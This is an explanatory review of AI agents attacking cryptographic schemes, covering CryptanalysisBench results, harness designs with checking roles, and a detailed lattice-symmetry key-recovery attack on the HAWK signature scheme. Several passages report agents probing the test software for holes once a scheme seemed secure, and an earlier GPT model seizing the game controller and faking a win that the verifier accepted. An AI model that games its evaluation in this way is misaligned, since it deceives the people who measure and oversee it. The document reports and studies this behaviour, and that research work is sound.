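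This check requires an extra encryption every time, and KINDI's designers left it out. To justify the decision, their submission included a lemma, a supporting step in the security proof, which stated that only one ciphertext could produce any given shared key. If that were true, every altered ciphertext would give a different key.

The lemma is false. Lattice schemes remove the small errors in their equations by rounding when they decrypt, so a slightly altered ciphertext can round to the same message. The attacker can use this to measure the errors. Suppose a receiver decrypts any number below 25 as a 0, and a ciphertext gives 7, a value only the receiver knows. The attacker adds 1, then 2, and so on. The result stays 0 up to 17 but flips at 18, when the total reaches 25, so the attacker learns that the hidden value was 7. In a real scheme, the hidden value depends on the secret key and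 on numbers the attacker chose when preparing the ciphertext. Enough measurements give a system of equations for the key.

Only Mythos 5 found this attack, and it built its measurement tool from KINDI's published code. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either design flaw. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) predicts that language models will find more errors in security proofs. KINDI is a good example of where to look for them, because its designers replaced a standard defence with a mathematical claim that an agent could test.

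### False weaknesses in the scaled-down versions

Most of the genuine cryptanalysis in Tier 2 came from the weakened versions, where models used textbook methods. One of these, the integral attack, works on four-round AES. The attacker encrypts 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, the XOR of the 256 results is zero in every byte position. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes that part of the round and checks whether the XOR there is zero. A wrong guess passes about one time in 256, so a second set of messages is usually enough to rule out any that remain.

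At the easy level, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes with genuine cryptanalysis, and the other models broke between 13 and 21. At the hard level, Mythos 5 broke about eight that way, and the others about one each. But GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each have 12 wins at the hard level, nearly all of which must have come from bugs, gaps in specifications or scaling mistakes. The percentages for hard versions therefore greatly overstate what most models can do.

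Scaling mistakes arise because it is hard to weaken a scheme evenly. For AES and ChaCha, cryptographers have settled conventions about which rounds to remove. Most other schemes have no such convention, so Fluri and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read the specification and propose smaller parameters. (Opus 4.8 was also one of the models under test, but it won no more often through scaling mistakes than the others did.)

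Reducing one parameter of an algorithm without adjusting the others can create a weakness that the original doesn't have. For example, a hash function might read one word of the message in each of 16 steps. If a script cuts the steps to eight but leaves the message at 16 words, the last eight words no longer affect the hash, so changing any of them produces a collision. This happened with Twister. In the key-exchange scheme Mersenne-756839, a parameter shrank but a block of memory that depended on it stayed at full size.

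Each model had eight or nine wins of this type, mostly on easy versions. If each win involved a different scheme, they would be about a third of GLM-5.2's total of 24 but only a seventh of Mythos 5's 61. A model can also win fairly against a version that is weaker than intended. The hash function FSB was supposed to become harder to break at each level, but a known collision attack remained practical at all three, and most of the models used it.

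### Why attempts fail

When a model failed to break a Tier 1 scheme, it had usually found the right weakness and often named the right attack, but ran out of time before it had a working program. None of the five models broke SIKE in two hours, though the attack has been public since 2022. Sonnet 5 often analyzed the scheme correctly but failed to finish both required files, the attack script and the choice of game.

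Agents also wasted time on open-ended searches, in which they translated a cipher into conditions for a SAT solver and ran the solver with no time limit. This can work on small versions, but Mythos 5 got no answer when it tried this on four-round ChaCha. On 18-round Simon, a small cipher, Opus 4.8 concluded several times that it should use a differential or a related attack, but each time it went back to the solver.

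On three authenticated-encryption schemes (CLAE, TRIAD and SIV-TEM-PHOTON-AEAD), Opus 4.8 pursued a harder goal than it needed and failed. Forging a message would have been enough, and each of the other models did this. Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, had broken all three schemes.

On full-strength schemes, models usually concluded that the algorithm was secure, and most then spent the remaining time looking for holes in the test software. They tried alternative spellings of a ciphertext that the rules forbade them to decrypt, sent malformed requests and searched for undocumented functions. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, running hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the game controller and set up a fake one that reported a win, and the verifier accepted the result.

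The instructions may have encouraged this. They told every agent that its algorithm could be broken efficiently, which was probably untrue of many full-strength schemes, and that it should keep going if it failed. Opus 4.8 had the same instructions but wrote its own copy of the algorithm, checked the copy against the real oracle, tested an attack and reported that the attack had failed.

Fluri and colleagues then gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and the number of Tier 2 schemes it broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours. Across Tier 2, it solved 57 tasks that it had failed in the two-hour run and failed 12 that it had solved. In about 49 of the 57, it had already located the weakness in the shorter run. For a weakened version of the signature scheme MQDSS, the best attack it found in two hours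 needed 45 processor-hours, or more than five hours on eight cores. With more time, it found a way to reject wrong candidates with almost no computation, which made the attack nearly instant.

More time helped less with full-strength designs. Mythos 5 broke nine more full-strength Tier 2 schemes, but mostly by exploiting errors in the reference code. In some of its remaining failures, it had found a real collision or recovered a key but failed to turn the result into a working attack. A person might have been able to finish several of these attacks.

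### Recall or derivation

Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, so a model might succeed by reproducing an attack from its training data. The rules forbade agents from looking up their targets online, and a check of the logs found no such searches, but this doesn't rule out recall from training.

The logs contain clear examples of models recalling published attacks. The Claude models recognized FEAL-4, a cipher that students often learn to break, and named the differential attack almost immediately. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 mentioned no earlier work. They wrote the cipher as a set of conditions for the solver Z3 and recovered the key from a few dozen chosen messages. Sonnet 5 recognized the published attack but used Z3 anyway.

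The logs don't fully show whether an agent remembered an attack or worked it out, because agents were instructed not to recall known solutions and might present a remembered attack as a derivation. On TRIAD, for example, Mythos 5 wrote, "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles".

AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean post-quantum competition, is a cleaner test. Three cryptographers published an efficient attack on its core function, AIM2, in May 2026. The disclosed training data of all the models ends in January 2026 or earlier, before the attack was published.

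AIM2 scrambles a secret together with a public value called an initialization vector, or IV. The attack assumes that someone misuses AIM2 by reusing the same secret with many IVs, each of which gives the attacker more equations. These equations are hard to solve because they contain products of unknown bits, such as *xy*. Linearization replaces each product with a new unknown, *z* = *xy*, and treats the result as a linear system. The replacements add many unknowns, so the method needs many equations.

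The published linearization needs about 109 IVs and 23 minutes. A more powerful method by the same cryptographers treats the whole 128-bit secret as one unknown and eliminates the other variables until a single polynomial remains. It takes less than a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

Fluri and colleagues ran six models, including the older Opus 4.7, with different numbers of IVs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret with about 256 IVs, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 recovered it with 150 and with 25. No model recovered it with 15 or 11. Every successful model used linearization. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also used a trick that is not in the published attack. They combined pairs of equations to cancel the secret out of some terms, which reduced the requirement to about 24 IVs.

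This is good evidence that models can derive a working attack on a scheme without having read one. No model reproduced the more powerful method, which suggests a limit to this ability. The failures with 11 IVs are less informative, because the published attack would take longer than the benchmark's usual two hours. Luck also played a part, since the models that won with 25 IVs lost with 256, even though any attack that works with 25 also works with 256. Models tended to win when they wrote their own small solver and to lose when they gave the same equations to a general package such as SageMath.

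One recent scheme is not enough to show whether the models remembered attacks on the other 48, most of which are much older. SpoC and KINDI are better evidence of original work, because no attack on either was known.

### Newer results and neglected targets

On 20 November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax published results from running an unreleased model on Tier 2 with the same setup. The results are a list of individual breaks, which can't be compared directly with the July percentages, but several went deeper than the earlier breaks.

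In July, the models had beaten the hash function Blender and the key-exchange scheme LOCKER only through bugs in the reference code, but MiniMax's model later broke the designs themselves. It found collisions in full Blender-256 within 2.3 seconds on one processor core. For LOCKER, it repaired the faulty code and then solved the underlying mathematical problem, recovering the shared secret in two seconds. To do this, it reduced a matrix from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes.

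In about six seconds, the model also recovered an equivalent secret key for ROLLO-I-128, a related scheme that had reached the second round of NIST's post-quantum process. It found collisions in the hash function Waterfall-256 in 0.045 seconds; earlier attacks had been only theoretical. Mythos 5 had already broken the hard reduced version of Waterfall in July, so in this case, breaking a weakened version did indicate that the full version would soon be broken.

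The July result, in which two of 14 breaks were design flaws, is therefore out of date as a measure of what models can do. Reference code is still an easy target. MiniMax's model found more than a dozen unreported bugs, including one in the code for the signature scheme DRS, where a programmer had typed one ampersand instead of two. That bug let the model forge signatures in less than a second using only the public key.

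Published constructions outside competitions are also promising targets. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents propose and test attacks on such constructions before a person reviewed the results. The agents broke eight constructions and found no attack on three other targets. One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope in that the sender fixes a message now and reveals it later. The flaw let the sender reveal any message, not just the one originally fixed.

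Naskrecki found that each failure was in how the construction used its underlying hard problem, so the agents didn't have to solve the problem itself. They looked for an algebraic step that exposed something it should have hidden, or for a proof that assumed a different distribution of random errors from the one the scheme used. SpoC had a similar flaw. Its permutation was sound, but the scheme around it exposed the state.

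Researchers may have studied such places relatively little. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), a draft study that AI models carried out under the supervision of the cryptographer Matthew Green, counted 2,877 research items by roughly 3,240 people on the assumptions behind public-key encryption. It estimates that lattices have received about 1.7 times as much work as the main elliptic-curve problem. Many schemes share these assumptions, so researchers have good reason to study them. A single scheme that left a competition early has often received little attention of its own, which makes it a better target for an agent, though breaking it usually affects nobody.

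The ciphers in the challenge set have been studied for years and are still in use. Fluri and colleagues report no successful attack on any of them. The known attack that needs the least computation is on 14 rounds of Speck, and a model would have to make it roughly 150,000 times faster to finish within the two-hour limit. Mythos found no attack on AES stronger than the one Anthropic published on seven rounds, and none on all ten, which Aumasson considers perhaps the more significant result.

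## Setting up the agents and giving them the literature

Each agent in CryptanalysisBench worked alone and without the literature on its target. Fluri and colleagues ran the models in terminus-2, a general-purpose agent program, on a Linux machine with eight processor cores and 20 gigabytes of memory. This is a sensible way to compare models, but researchers who want a new attack usually give their agents more to work with, including a library of papers and sometimes a team of other agents.

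### What goes into a harness

A useful harness can be quite small. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, describes the one he uses. He types instructions to ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They run in a sandbox, where they can install and run programs without affecting the rest of the machine. The sandbox contains SageMath, tools for writing fast programs in Rust, the proof-checking language Lean and a large collection of research papers.

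The tools handle tasks that language models do badly on their own. A model that multiplies large matrices without running code will make mistakes, so it should write a few lines of Python or Sage instead. A solver can search far more cases than a model could write out. Sage is convenient but often slow, so Saarinen validates an attack there before asking for a fast version.

He doesn't think anyone can reliably get advanced work out of a single prompt. When he tried to implement a claimed attack on HAWK with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, he first had the models extract the steps from the paper. He then built the program piece by piece, with a test for each piece and a toy version of HAWK to try it on. After two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts, the experiments had exposed a problem with the paper's running-time estimate. He also has models from different companies check each other's work, because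 they were trained differently.

Olejnik, whose background is in IT law, not lattice research, works in a similar way. He uses AI to generate attack ideas, tests them and throws most away. One target was a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data, and he found a failure the day he started looking.

Searches that last for days need written notes because they produce far more text than a model can take in at once. In Anthropic's work on seven-round AES, the agent that found the central idea started by reading earlier agents' findings and critiques of their work, then wrote a report for later agents. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), the harness let these searches continue between human prompts and let the model change parts of its own working loop.

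Running several agents at once saves time and lets a good idea survive one agent's mistake. In the HAWK run, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

Researchers also need to keep the target fixed, because agents that make no progress tend to drift towards something easier, such as a weaker version of the cipher or a different cipher. A fixed compute budget is useful because it defines what counts as a practical attack, and an agent that knows it has a laptop will look for a different attack from one that has a cluster. Depending on the hardware, an attack might have to take fewer than 2^32, 2^40 or 2^52 operations. At five nanoseconds per operation, one processor core would need 21 seconds, an hour and a half, and about 260 days respectively.

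Fluri and colleagues warn that running too many tasks in parallel can overload the model provider's service. Agents may then score worse because they spend their two-hour time limit waiting for the model to respond.

### Giving up too early and trusting a bad derivation

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate, open-source harness. The group is based mainly at Tsinghua University and includes Xiaoyun Wang, whose team published collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004. They designed the harness around two opposite errors that language models make in cryptanalysis.

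They use the term "authority hallucination" for an error in which a model reads that an approach won't work and abandons it, although the source may have ruled out only one version. For example, a model may read that an attack fails for symmetric messages and conclude that it fails for all messages. A drawback of sharing notes from earlier sessions is that they can cause the same error as published papers.

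There is independent evidence for this error. Anthropic's model at first wouldn't work on AES because it considered further progress impossible. In the AIMer test, with about 256 initialization vectors available, Opus 4.7 recalled textbook figures for the computation needed to attack an earlier version of the scheme's core function. It then dropped linearization, the method with which Opus 4.8 succeeded.

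The opposite error, "reasoning hallucination", is to trust a derivation that contains a subtle mistake. Suppose an attack must satisfy 40 one-bit conditions and the attacker seems to control 48 bits of the message. About 2^8, or 256, messages should then work. But if the hash function's padding rules fix ten of those bits, only 38 are free, and the expected number of working messages drops to 2^-2, or 1/4. The attack probably doesn't exist, even though the rest of the argument may be correct. Liu and colleagues also saw models leave part of an attack's complexity out of their estimates or use parameters that weren't permitted.

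Running a small attack exposes such mistakes. An attack that takes 2^90 operations is too large to run, so a person may have to check dozens of pages of algebra by hand.

Encouragement helps an agent get past obstacles that aren't real, but an agent urged to believe an attack exists is a poor judge of whether it has found one. Liu and colleagues therefore assign encouragement and criticism to separate agents with different permissions.

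### The roles in the open framework

A person starts a run by supplying the algorithm's specification, the exact version to attack, the queries the attacker may make, the winning condition and the available hardware. They can also suggest attacks. The Principal, the agent in overall charge, checks the algorithm against test vectors (inputs with known outputs), fixes the goal and budget, and hands the research to the Coordinator. The Principal then sleeps, because monitoring every step would fill its memory and run up a large bill. It wakes if a person sends a message, or if the Coordinator reports a verified milestone or asks whether to stop.

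The Coordinator starts several Theory Agents with different opening questions. They search the literature, derive attacks and call solvers. At first they work separately so that they don't all settle on the same idea. Later they share their findings on a message board, where they can address each other by name and attach equations, data files or counterexamples. The board separates results that the software has confirmed from unconfirmed claims.

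As evidence comes in, the Coordinator shuts down refuted lines of work and opens new ones. Some of the new agents receive confirmed results. Others receive only the original specification, which is useful when all the existing agents seem to be overlooking the same thing.

If a route stalls, the Promoter reads the failed attempts and looks for restrictions that the agents imposed on themselves. It might ask whether the specification required symmetric inputs or whether the first attempt happened to use them. It can recommend a small experiment or a fresh agent, but it can't approve a claim or change the target.

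Every claim must pass the Referees, who separately examine the mathematics, the code and the scope. They receive the specification, a frozen copy of the claim and the raw evidence, but can't see the message board or any of the encouragement. They must rebuild the algorithm and the tests from scratch, without importing the other agents' code, because the check could otherwise miss a bug in that code. They also count all the resources an attack needs, including those used in preparation, which papers often leave out. If a Referee raises a serious objection, the claim can't advance until someone resolves it.

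Once a theory passes, Engineers write programs tailored to the cipher, the attack and the hardware. The speeds they measure can lead to changes in the attack's parameters.

The Knowledge Stewards look for partial results that might combine into an attack. For example, one Theory Agent may have found a way through a cipher's first rounds while another has found a pattern in its last rounds. A Steward then puts the two agents in touch. The Stewards also record verified findings on short cards, sorted into lemmas, techniques and results about particular targets. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the system can also withdraw the cards that depend on it.

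The instructions for each role are plain text files that people can read and edit. A separate Python program enforces the permissions, so keeping Referees apart from the other agents doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. The program also prevents changes to the tools that check finished attacks, which should make it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the test, as a GPT model did in an early version of CryptanalysisBench.

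When two agents disagree about a number, the framework calls for a small computation to settle it. A search can stop when a solver proves that no solution exists or when the agents establish a firm lower bound on the cost. The solver's proof holds only under the conditions the agents gave it, so the Promoter still has reason to ask what they assumed.

### Whether the roles matter

Liu and colleagues report thirteen practical results on weakened versions of the hash function Keccak and on hash functions built from reduced-round AES. The results are easy to check, but they don't show how much the roles contributed, because Liu and colleagues report no comparison in which the same models attack the same targets without a Promoter or without Referees. They say others could use the published code to compare teams of agents with single agents.

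Their most prominent result, a collision for a six-round version of Keccak, is awkward evidence for the Promoter because it came after human intervention. The search had stalled and the model had concluded that no attack was possible when a person told it, "I know someone has already solved it." This was false, as no public solution existed. The model then reexamined whether a certain symmetry had to hold from the start or only in the middle rounds, and this led to the attack.

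The incident inspired Liu and colleagues to make encouragement a formal part of their method, without the false premise. It suggests that encouragement can restart a search that has stopped too early, but it doesn't show that an agent can give that encouragement as well as a person, or that a fresh agent would have failed without it.

The evidence that the Referees helped is somewhat better, because they caught specific errors. In the six-round attack, they found that a parallel search would produce false matches if its starting points came from too small a set. In another attack on Keccak, they noticed that a derivation had excluded the all-zero starting state. Ordinary testing might have caught both errors, but probably later and after wasting computer time.

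Anthropic got its results on HAWK and AES with less structure. The table compares the main set-ups.

| Set-up | Agents | What restarts a stalled search | What checks a claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptanalysisBench | One, in a general-purpose loop | Only the agent itself | A program that runs the attack |
| HAWK run | Several at once, exchanging messages | Another worker | The agents' own test program |
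| Seven-round AES run | Agents that read earlier agents' reports | A person | Experiments and written critiques |
| Open framework | Separate roles with fixed permissions | The Promoter or a person | Referees who can't see the discussion |

Anthropic's harnesses had no permanent optimist, so a researcher sent the encouragement during the work on AES. Claude responded to one such message by rewriting its own harness to tell agents to look for genuinely new ideas. On HAWK, the human operator mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to track ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. A major result therefore doesn't require an elaborate division of labor. But both errors that worry Liu and colleagues also threatened Anthropic's work on AES, and people spent a lot of time dealing with them.

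Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on model use for each of its two main attacks, while Liu and colleagues spent under $1,000 in total on their thirteen, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. The difference in cost can't be credited to the harness, because the targets and models were different. Liu and colleagues expect the published version of their harness, an early preview, to perform modestly and fall short of their own runs.

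Encouraging agents to keep believing that an attack is possible could also lead them to look for holes in the test software, as many agents in CryptanalysisBench did after judging a full-strength scheme secure. This encouragement is safer when the harness has a fixed target and the agents can't alter its checks.

### Handing agents the published attack

A library of papers is meant to save agents from rediscovering known results. Fluri and colleagues tested how much this helps by rerunning the agents on the 49 Tier 1 schemes with a description of the known attack in the working directory. The description was usually a research paper. For schemes that were broken early in a NIST competition and had no such paper, it was the relevant discussion from NIST's comment thread.

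| Model | Broken without the paper | Broken with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 44 |

Only the gain for Opus 4.8 is large. The other two may be partly luck, because a difference of two or three schemes could come from variation between runs. In its sixteen-hour rerun, Mythos 5 failed 12 Tier 2 tasks that it had solved in two hours.

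Opus 4.8 gained most because it had often attacked the wrong problem without the paper. On CLAE, TRIAD and SIV-TEM-PHOTON-AEAD, it had tried for more than a forgery, and with the paper it forged all three. On the key-exchange scheme BIG QUAKE, it had tried to solve the underlying hard decoding problem, but with the paper it noticed a hash in the ciphertext that made decoding unnecessary. On Round2, Sonnet 5 had spent all its time trying to reduce an 801-dimensional lattice. With the paper, it recomputed the sender's random choices from public parts of the ciphertext.

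In these cases the paper mainly helped the agent choose a target. It only occasionally supplied the answer itself, as when Opus 4.8 copied a worked collision for the hash function EnRUPT after its own search had failed. On SIKE, the agents knew the right attack but still couldn't write a working program for it. Fluri and colleagues conclude that implementation limits models on Tier 1. That conclusion fits Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.8, which improved a good deal once it had better directions.

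Sonnet 5 did worse on the signature scheme pqsigrm when it was given the paper. Without it, the model had forged a signature in seconds, directly from the public equation that verifies signatures. After reading the paper, it tried to recover the whole secret key by the published method, which takes about 4,000 queries and a lot of linear algebra, and it didn't finish. The paper was correct, but the attack it described took more work and achieved more than the game required, and the model never looked for an easier one.

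The experiment measures the effect of having access to a paper rather than of reading it, since the agent never opened the file in close to half of the successful attempts. Sonnet 5 came across the paper for a scheme called Qameleon, took it for "a leaked solution artifact" and broke the scheme without it. The experiment also provides little evidence about new attacks, where no single paper contains the answer and the agent has to combine several that each contain part of it.

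Still, the results are a reason not to give every agent the same papers. A harness with several workers could give the papers to some and only the specification to others, much as the Coordinator in the open framework does when it starts fresh agents. The agents without papers might miss a known trick, but they might also find the quick forgery on pqsigrm.

### Closed and open-weight models

Researchers can't always use the model they prefer. Safeguards kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of CryptanalysisBench, so its scores don't show how good those models are at cryptanalysis. A group without colleagues at Anthropic would also have had trouble repeating the results for Mythos 5, which were the benchmark's best.

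Liu and colleagues used several models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and the open-weight models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They report that safeguards on commercial platforms often interrupted legitimate work mid-derivation, and that open-weight models were more reliable for long runs. Open weights also make research easier to repeat, because a group can keep the exact version it used and run it alongside its own solvers.

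In July 2026, choosing an open-weight model meant using a somewhat less capable one. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model in the benchmark, broke the fewest Tier 1 schemes and none that all the others missed. On a scheme called RLCE-KEM, it searched the source files and found a message from the designers' own analysis tool that named an attack that could break the scheme, but it kept looking for a weak random number generator. Opus 4.8 recognized the scheme and rebuilt the published attack from memory in about 100 minutes.

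Saarinen compares the restrictions on American models to the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and he wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. Liu and colleagues argue that a new cipher takes five to ten years to design and standardize, but once an AI system has found a break, others can reproduce it very quickly. They want designers and public evaluators to have equally strong tools before a cipher goes into use.

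Attackers can download open models too, which weakens the argument for access when a cipher already protects real traffic. Fluri and colleagues note that a model able to break deployed standards would be a serious offensive capability, because nobody can replace those standards quickly. The argument is much stronger for candidate schemes, because competitions exist to find flaws before anyone depends on the design. Most of the algorithms in CryptanalysisBench were such candidates, but the safeguards still blocked the tests.

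## Working from known theory to a running attack: the HAWK signature scheme

HAWK was one of those candidate schemes. By 2026, cryptographers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK's keys much easier to recover, but nobody had found one. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours of work and wrote a program that recovers keys for the smallest version. Straznickas and Weis, who both work at Anthropic, give the full mathematics in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026).

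### How HAWK signs

HAWK starts with the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and disguises it. In two dimensions, the squared length of a point (*u*, *v*) is *u*² + *v*². The secret key is a change of coordinates, for example *u* = 2*x* + *y* and *v* = *x* + *y*. In the new coordinates, the squared length is 5*x*² + 6*xy* + 2*y*².

The owner publishes this formula and keeps the change of coordinates secret. Anyone can compute lengths with the formula, but it doesn't show which points are the unit steps along the original axes. (They are (1, −1) and (1, −2), which both have length 1.) Someone who finds those points can build a change of coordinates that works as well as the secret one. This is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the change of coordinates that turns one description of a lattice into another description of the same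 lattice.

To sign a message, the owner hashes it with a random value into a list of zeros and ones, then halves every entry. The result is a target that usually lies between grid points, and the signature is a grid point close to it. Suppose the hash is (1, 1), so the target is (½, ½). Rounding down gives (0, 0), at a squared distance of 3.25 by the public formula. The owner can do better by converting the target to the secret coordinates, where it is (1.5, 1), rounding to (2, 1) and converting back to (1, 0). The squared distance is now 0.25. The verifier repeats the hash and checks the distance with the public formula. (The real scheme chooses at random among nearby points, because a fixed rounding rule would leak information about the key.)

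In two dimensions, an attacker could find a close point by trying a few, but this is hopeless in the 1,024 dimensions that HAWK-512 uses. A general change of coordinates in that many dimensions would have about a million entries. HAWK-512 instead splits the coordinates into two lists of 512 and uses a two-by-two matrix whose four entries are also lists of 512 numbers, or 2,048 numbers in all. Lists multiply like polynomials. Multiplying by the basic element, ζ, shifts every number one place along and flips the sign of the one that wraps around. The public formula is also a two-by-two matrix, and its regular form keeps HAWK's keys small by letting anyone rebuild two of its four lists from the other two.

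### What a symmetry gives away

An automorphism of a lattice is a symmetry that moves its points onto one another while preserving all lengths and keeping the origin in place. The two-dimensional grid has eight, which come from swapping the coordinates and flipping their signs.

Swapping *u* and *v* moves (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, 3*x* + *y*) in the public coordinates, and substituting these values into the public formula gives the same formula back. The swap leaves (0, 1) and its multiples in place and reverses (2, −3) and its multiples. Half the sum of these two points is (1, −1) and half their difference is (1, −2), which are the two unit steps the attacker wanted. An attacker who knows the symmetry can therefore replace one two-dimensional search with two one-dimensional searches.

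Some symmetries don't help the attacker. Reversing every point is always a symmetry, and so is a quarter turn, which moves (*x*, *y*) to (−3*x* − 2*y*, 5*x* + 3*y*) and which anyone can compute from the public formula. Both leave only the origin in place, so they don't split the grid into smaller pieces. Cryptographers call such symmetries trivial. The attacker needs a nontrivial one, such as the swap, but the obvious way to find the swap requires the secret key.

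### What earlier work had left open

HAWK has its own version of the quarter turn, called the symplectic automorphism. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to compute it from public information. This undermined an assumption behind HAWK's security against forgery, though it didn't reveal the key. The assumption was that an attacker who has seen many short vectors can't produce another one, apart from obvious variants. Applying the symmetry to a known short vector produces a new one, so HAWK's designers added these symplectic variants to the assumption's exceptions.

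Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK* (2025), showed that if an attacker had another such symmetry, recovering a key would reduce to finding a short vector in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. Because the time for lattice reduction grows exponentially with the dimension, the attacker would need only about the square root of the previous work.

They had no way to find such a symmetry. They took their theorem as evidence that finding one was hard, but added that HAWK's underlying problem might be easier than people assumed. The result was known in the field, since Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, presented it in *Hawk* (Pulles, 2025) at NIST's conference that September.

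*Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* (Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, 2025) attacked the kind of problem that underlies HAWK, but over number systems that fit inside the real numbers. HAWK's number system contains a square root of −1, so the attack doesn't cover it. *A reduction from Hawk to the principal ideal problem* (Chevignard, Mureau and colleagues) converted key recovery into a problem about quaternions, numbers for which the order of multiplication matters, but nobody had a fast solution to that problem either.

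NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026. A message in the NIST mailing list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted the agency as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK would be gaining "a more complete understanding" of its novel assumptions.

In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) then used the quaternion route to claim an attack whose running time grew only polynomially with the key size, which would have broken HAWK at any key size. The claim depended on four unproven assumptions, and nobody had run the attack. Saarinen (2026) implemented it with coding agents and, in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, reported running times consistent with exponential growth and traced the problem to the fourth assumption.

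### The missing symmetry

The symmetry that Mythos Preview used, which Straznickas and Weis call τ, flips the sign of every number in an odd place in a list, counting from zero. This replaces ζ with −ζ. Applying τ to two lists and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying them first and then applying τ.

In the secret coordinates, τ is plainly a symmetry of the grid, because it only changes signs. The difficulty is to express it in the public coordinates. If the secret matrix is *B*, the symmetry becomes

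*x* → *V*τ(*x*), where *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*).

Anyone can compute τ(*x*), but *V* depends on the secret. The attack therefore comes down to finding *V* from the public key.

For example, let *B* have the rows (1, ζ) and (0, 1). Then τ(*B*) has the rows (1, −ζ) and (0, 1), and *V* has the rows (1, −2ζ) and (0, 1). *V* also satisfies two conditions that an attacker can write down without knowing *B*.

First, flipping the signs twice changes nothing, so τ(*V*) must be the inverse of *V*. Inverting a matrix normally leads to complicated equations, but HAWK's secret matrix has determinant 1, so *V* does too. Inverting a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1 only swaps the two diagonal entries and changes the signs of the other two, so the condition is a set of linear equations. In the example, both τ and inversion turn −2ζ into 2ζ.

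Second, the symmetry must preserve lengths, which the public matrix *Q* determines. This condition contains products of unknowns, but the attacker can use the first condition to rewrite it as linear equations with coefficients taken from *Q*.

For HAWK-256, *V* contains 1,024 unknown whole numbers. The first condition leaves 512 of them free, and the second reduces that to 256. The solutions form a 256-dimensional lattice, with half the original lattice's 512 dimensions. Straznickas and Weis prove that *V* is among the shortest vectors in this smaller lattice, for a suitable measure of length. This holds for every key, so choosing larger secret numbers wouldn't have protected HAWK.

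Earlier attacks on this family of problems used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Straznickas and Weis know of none that used τ or any similar operation. Using conjugation in the same construction weakens the second condition, and the lattice for HAWK-256 then has 384 dimensions instead of 256. That would still have been an improvement, but a much smaller one.

### Finding the right short vector

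A lattice of 256 dimensions is still hard to search, but this one is known to be a disguised rectangular grid, with steps of length 1 along 129 axes and √2 along the other 127. The attacker has to find the axes, which is another lattice isomorphism problem at half the size.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had published a suitable method in 2023 for grids whose steps all have the same length. It splits a set of vectors into two blocks and improves each in turn, using exact searches for a shortest vector in about half the full dimension. The squared volume of the first block is a positive whole number that gets smaller in every round. When it reaches 1, the axes are easy to find.

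Ducas's proof fails when some steps have length √2, because the first half of a round may then make no progress. Straznickas and Weis prove that the second half makes up for it. They adapt earlier work by Bambury and Nguyen, who measured the progress of both halves together. As a result, every search for HAWK-*n* takes place in at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, or 129 for HAWK-256.

The method returns 129 pairs of shortest vectors, each pair consisting of a vector and its negative. Only one pair is ±*V*, and the attacker can recognize it by checking which coefficients are odd. Changing a number's sign doesn't affect whether it is odd, so τ(*B*) and *B* have odd coefficients in the same places. *V* must therefore have odd coefficients exactly where the identity matrix has its 1s, and none of the 128 other pairs meets this condition. The −2ζ in the small example is consistent with it because −2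 is even.

The last step uses van Gent and Pulles's theorem, which works like the coordinate swap above. The points that the symmetry leaves in place form a smaller grid, here with 256 dimensions. Ducas's method can again find the grid's axes with searches in at most 129 dimensions, and these axes give the attacker an equivalent secret key. Van Gent and Pulles had estimated the difficulty of this step with standard rules of thumb. Straznickas and Weis work out the exact shape of the grid, so they can prove a bound for the whole attack.

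### The new cost at each size

The designers proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use, while HAWK-256 was a practice target for cryptanalysts. The table compares the attack with the designers' estimates. A gate is one elementary logic operation.

| Version | Dimension of each search | Rough cost of one search | Total gates, proven bound | Total gates, usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | Not given | Not given |
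| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 | 2^150 → 2^80.8 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 | 2^288 → 2^146.5 |

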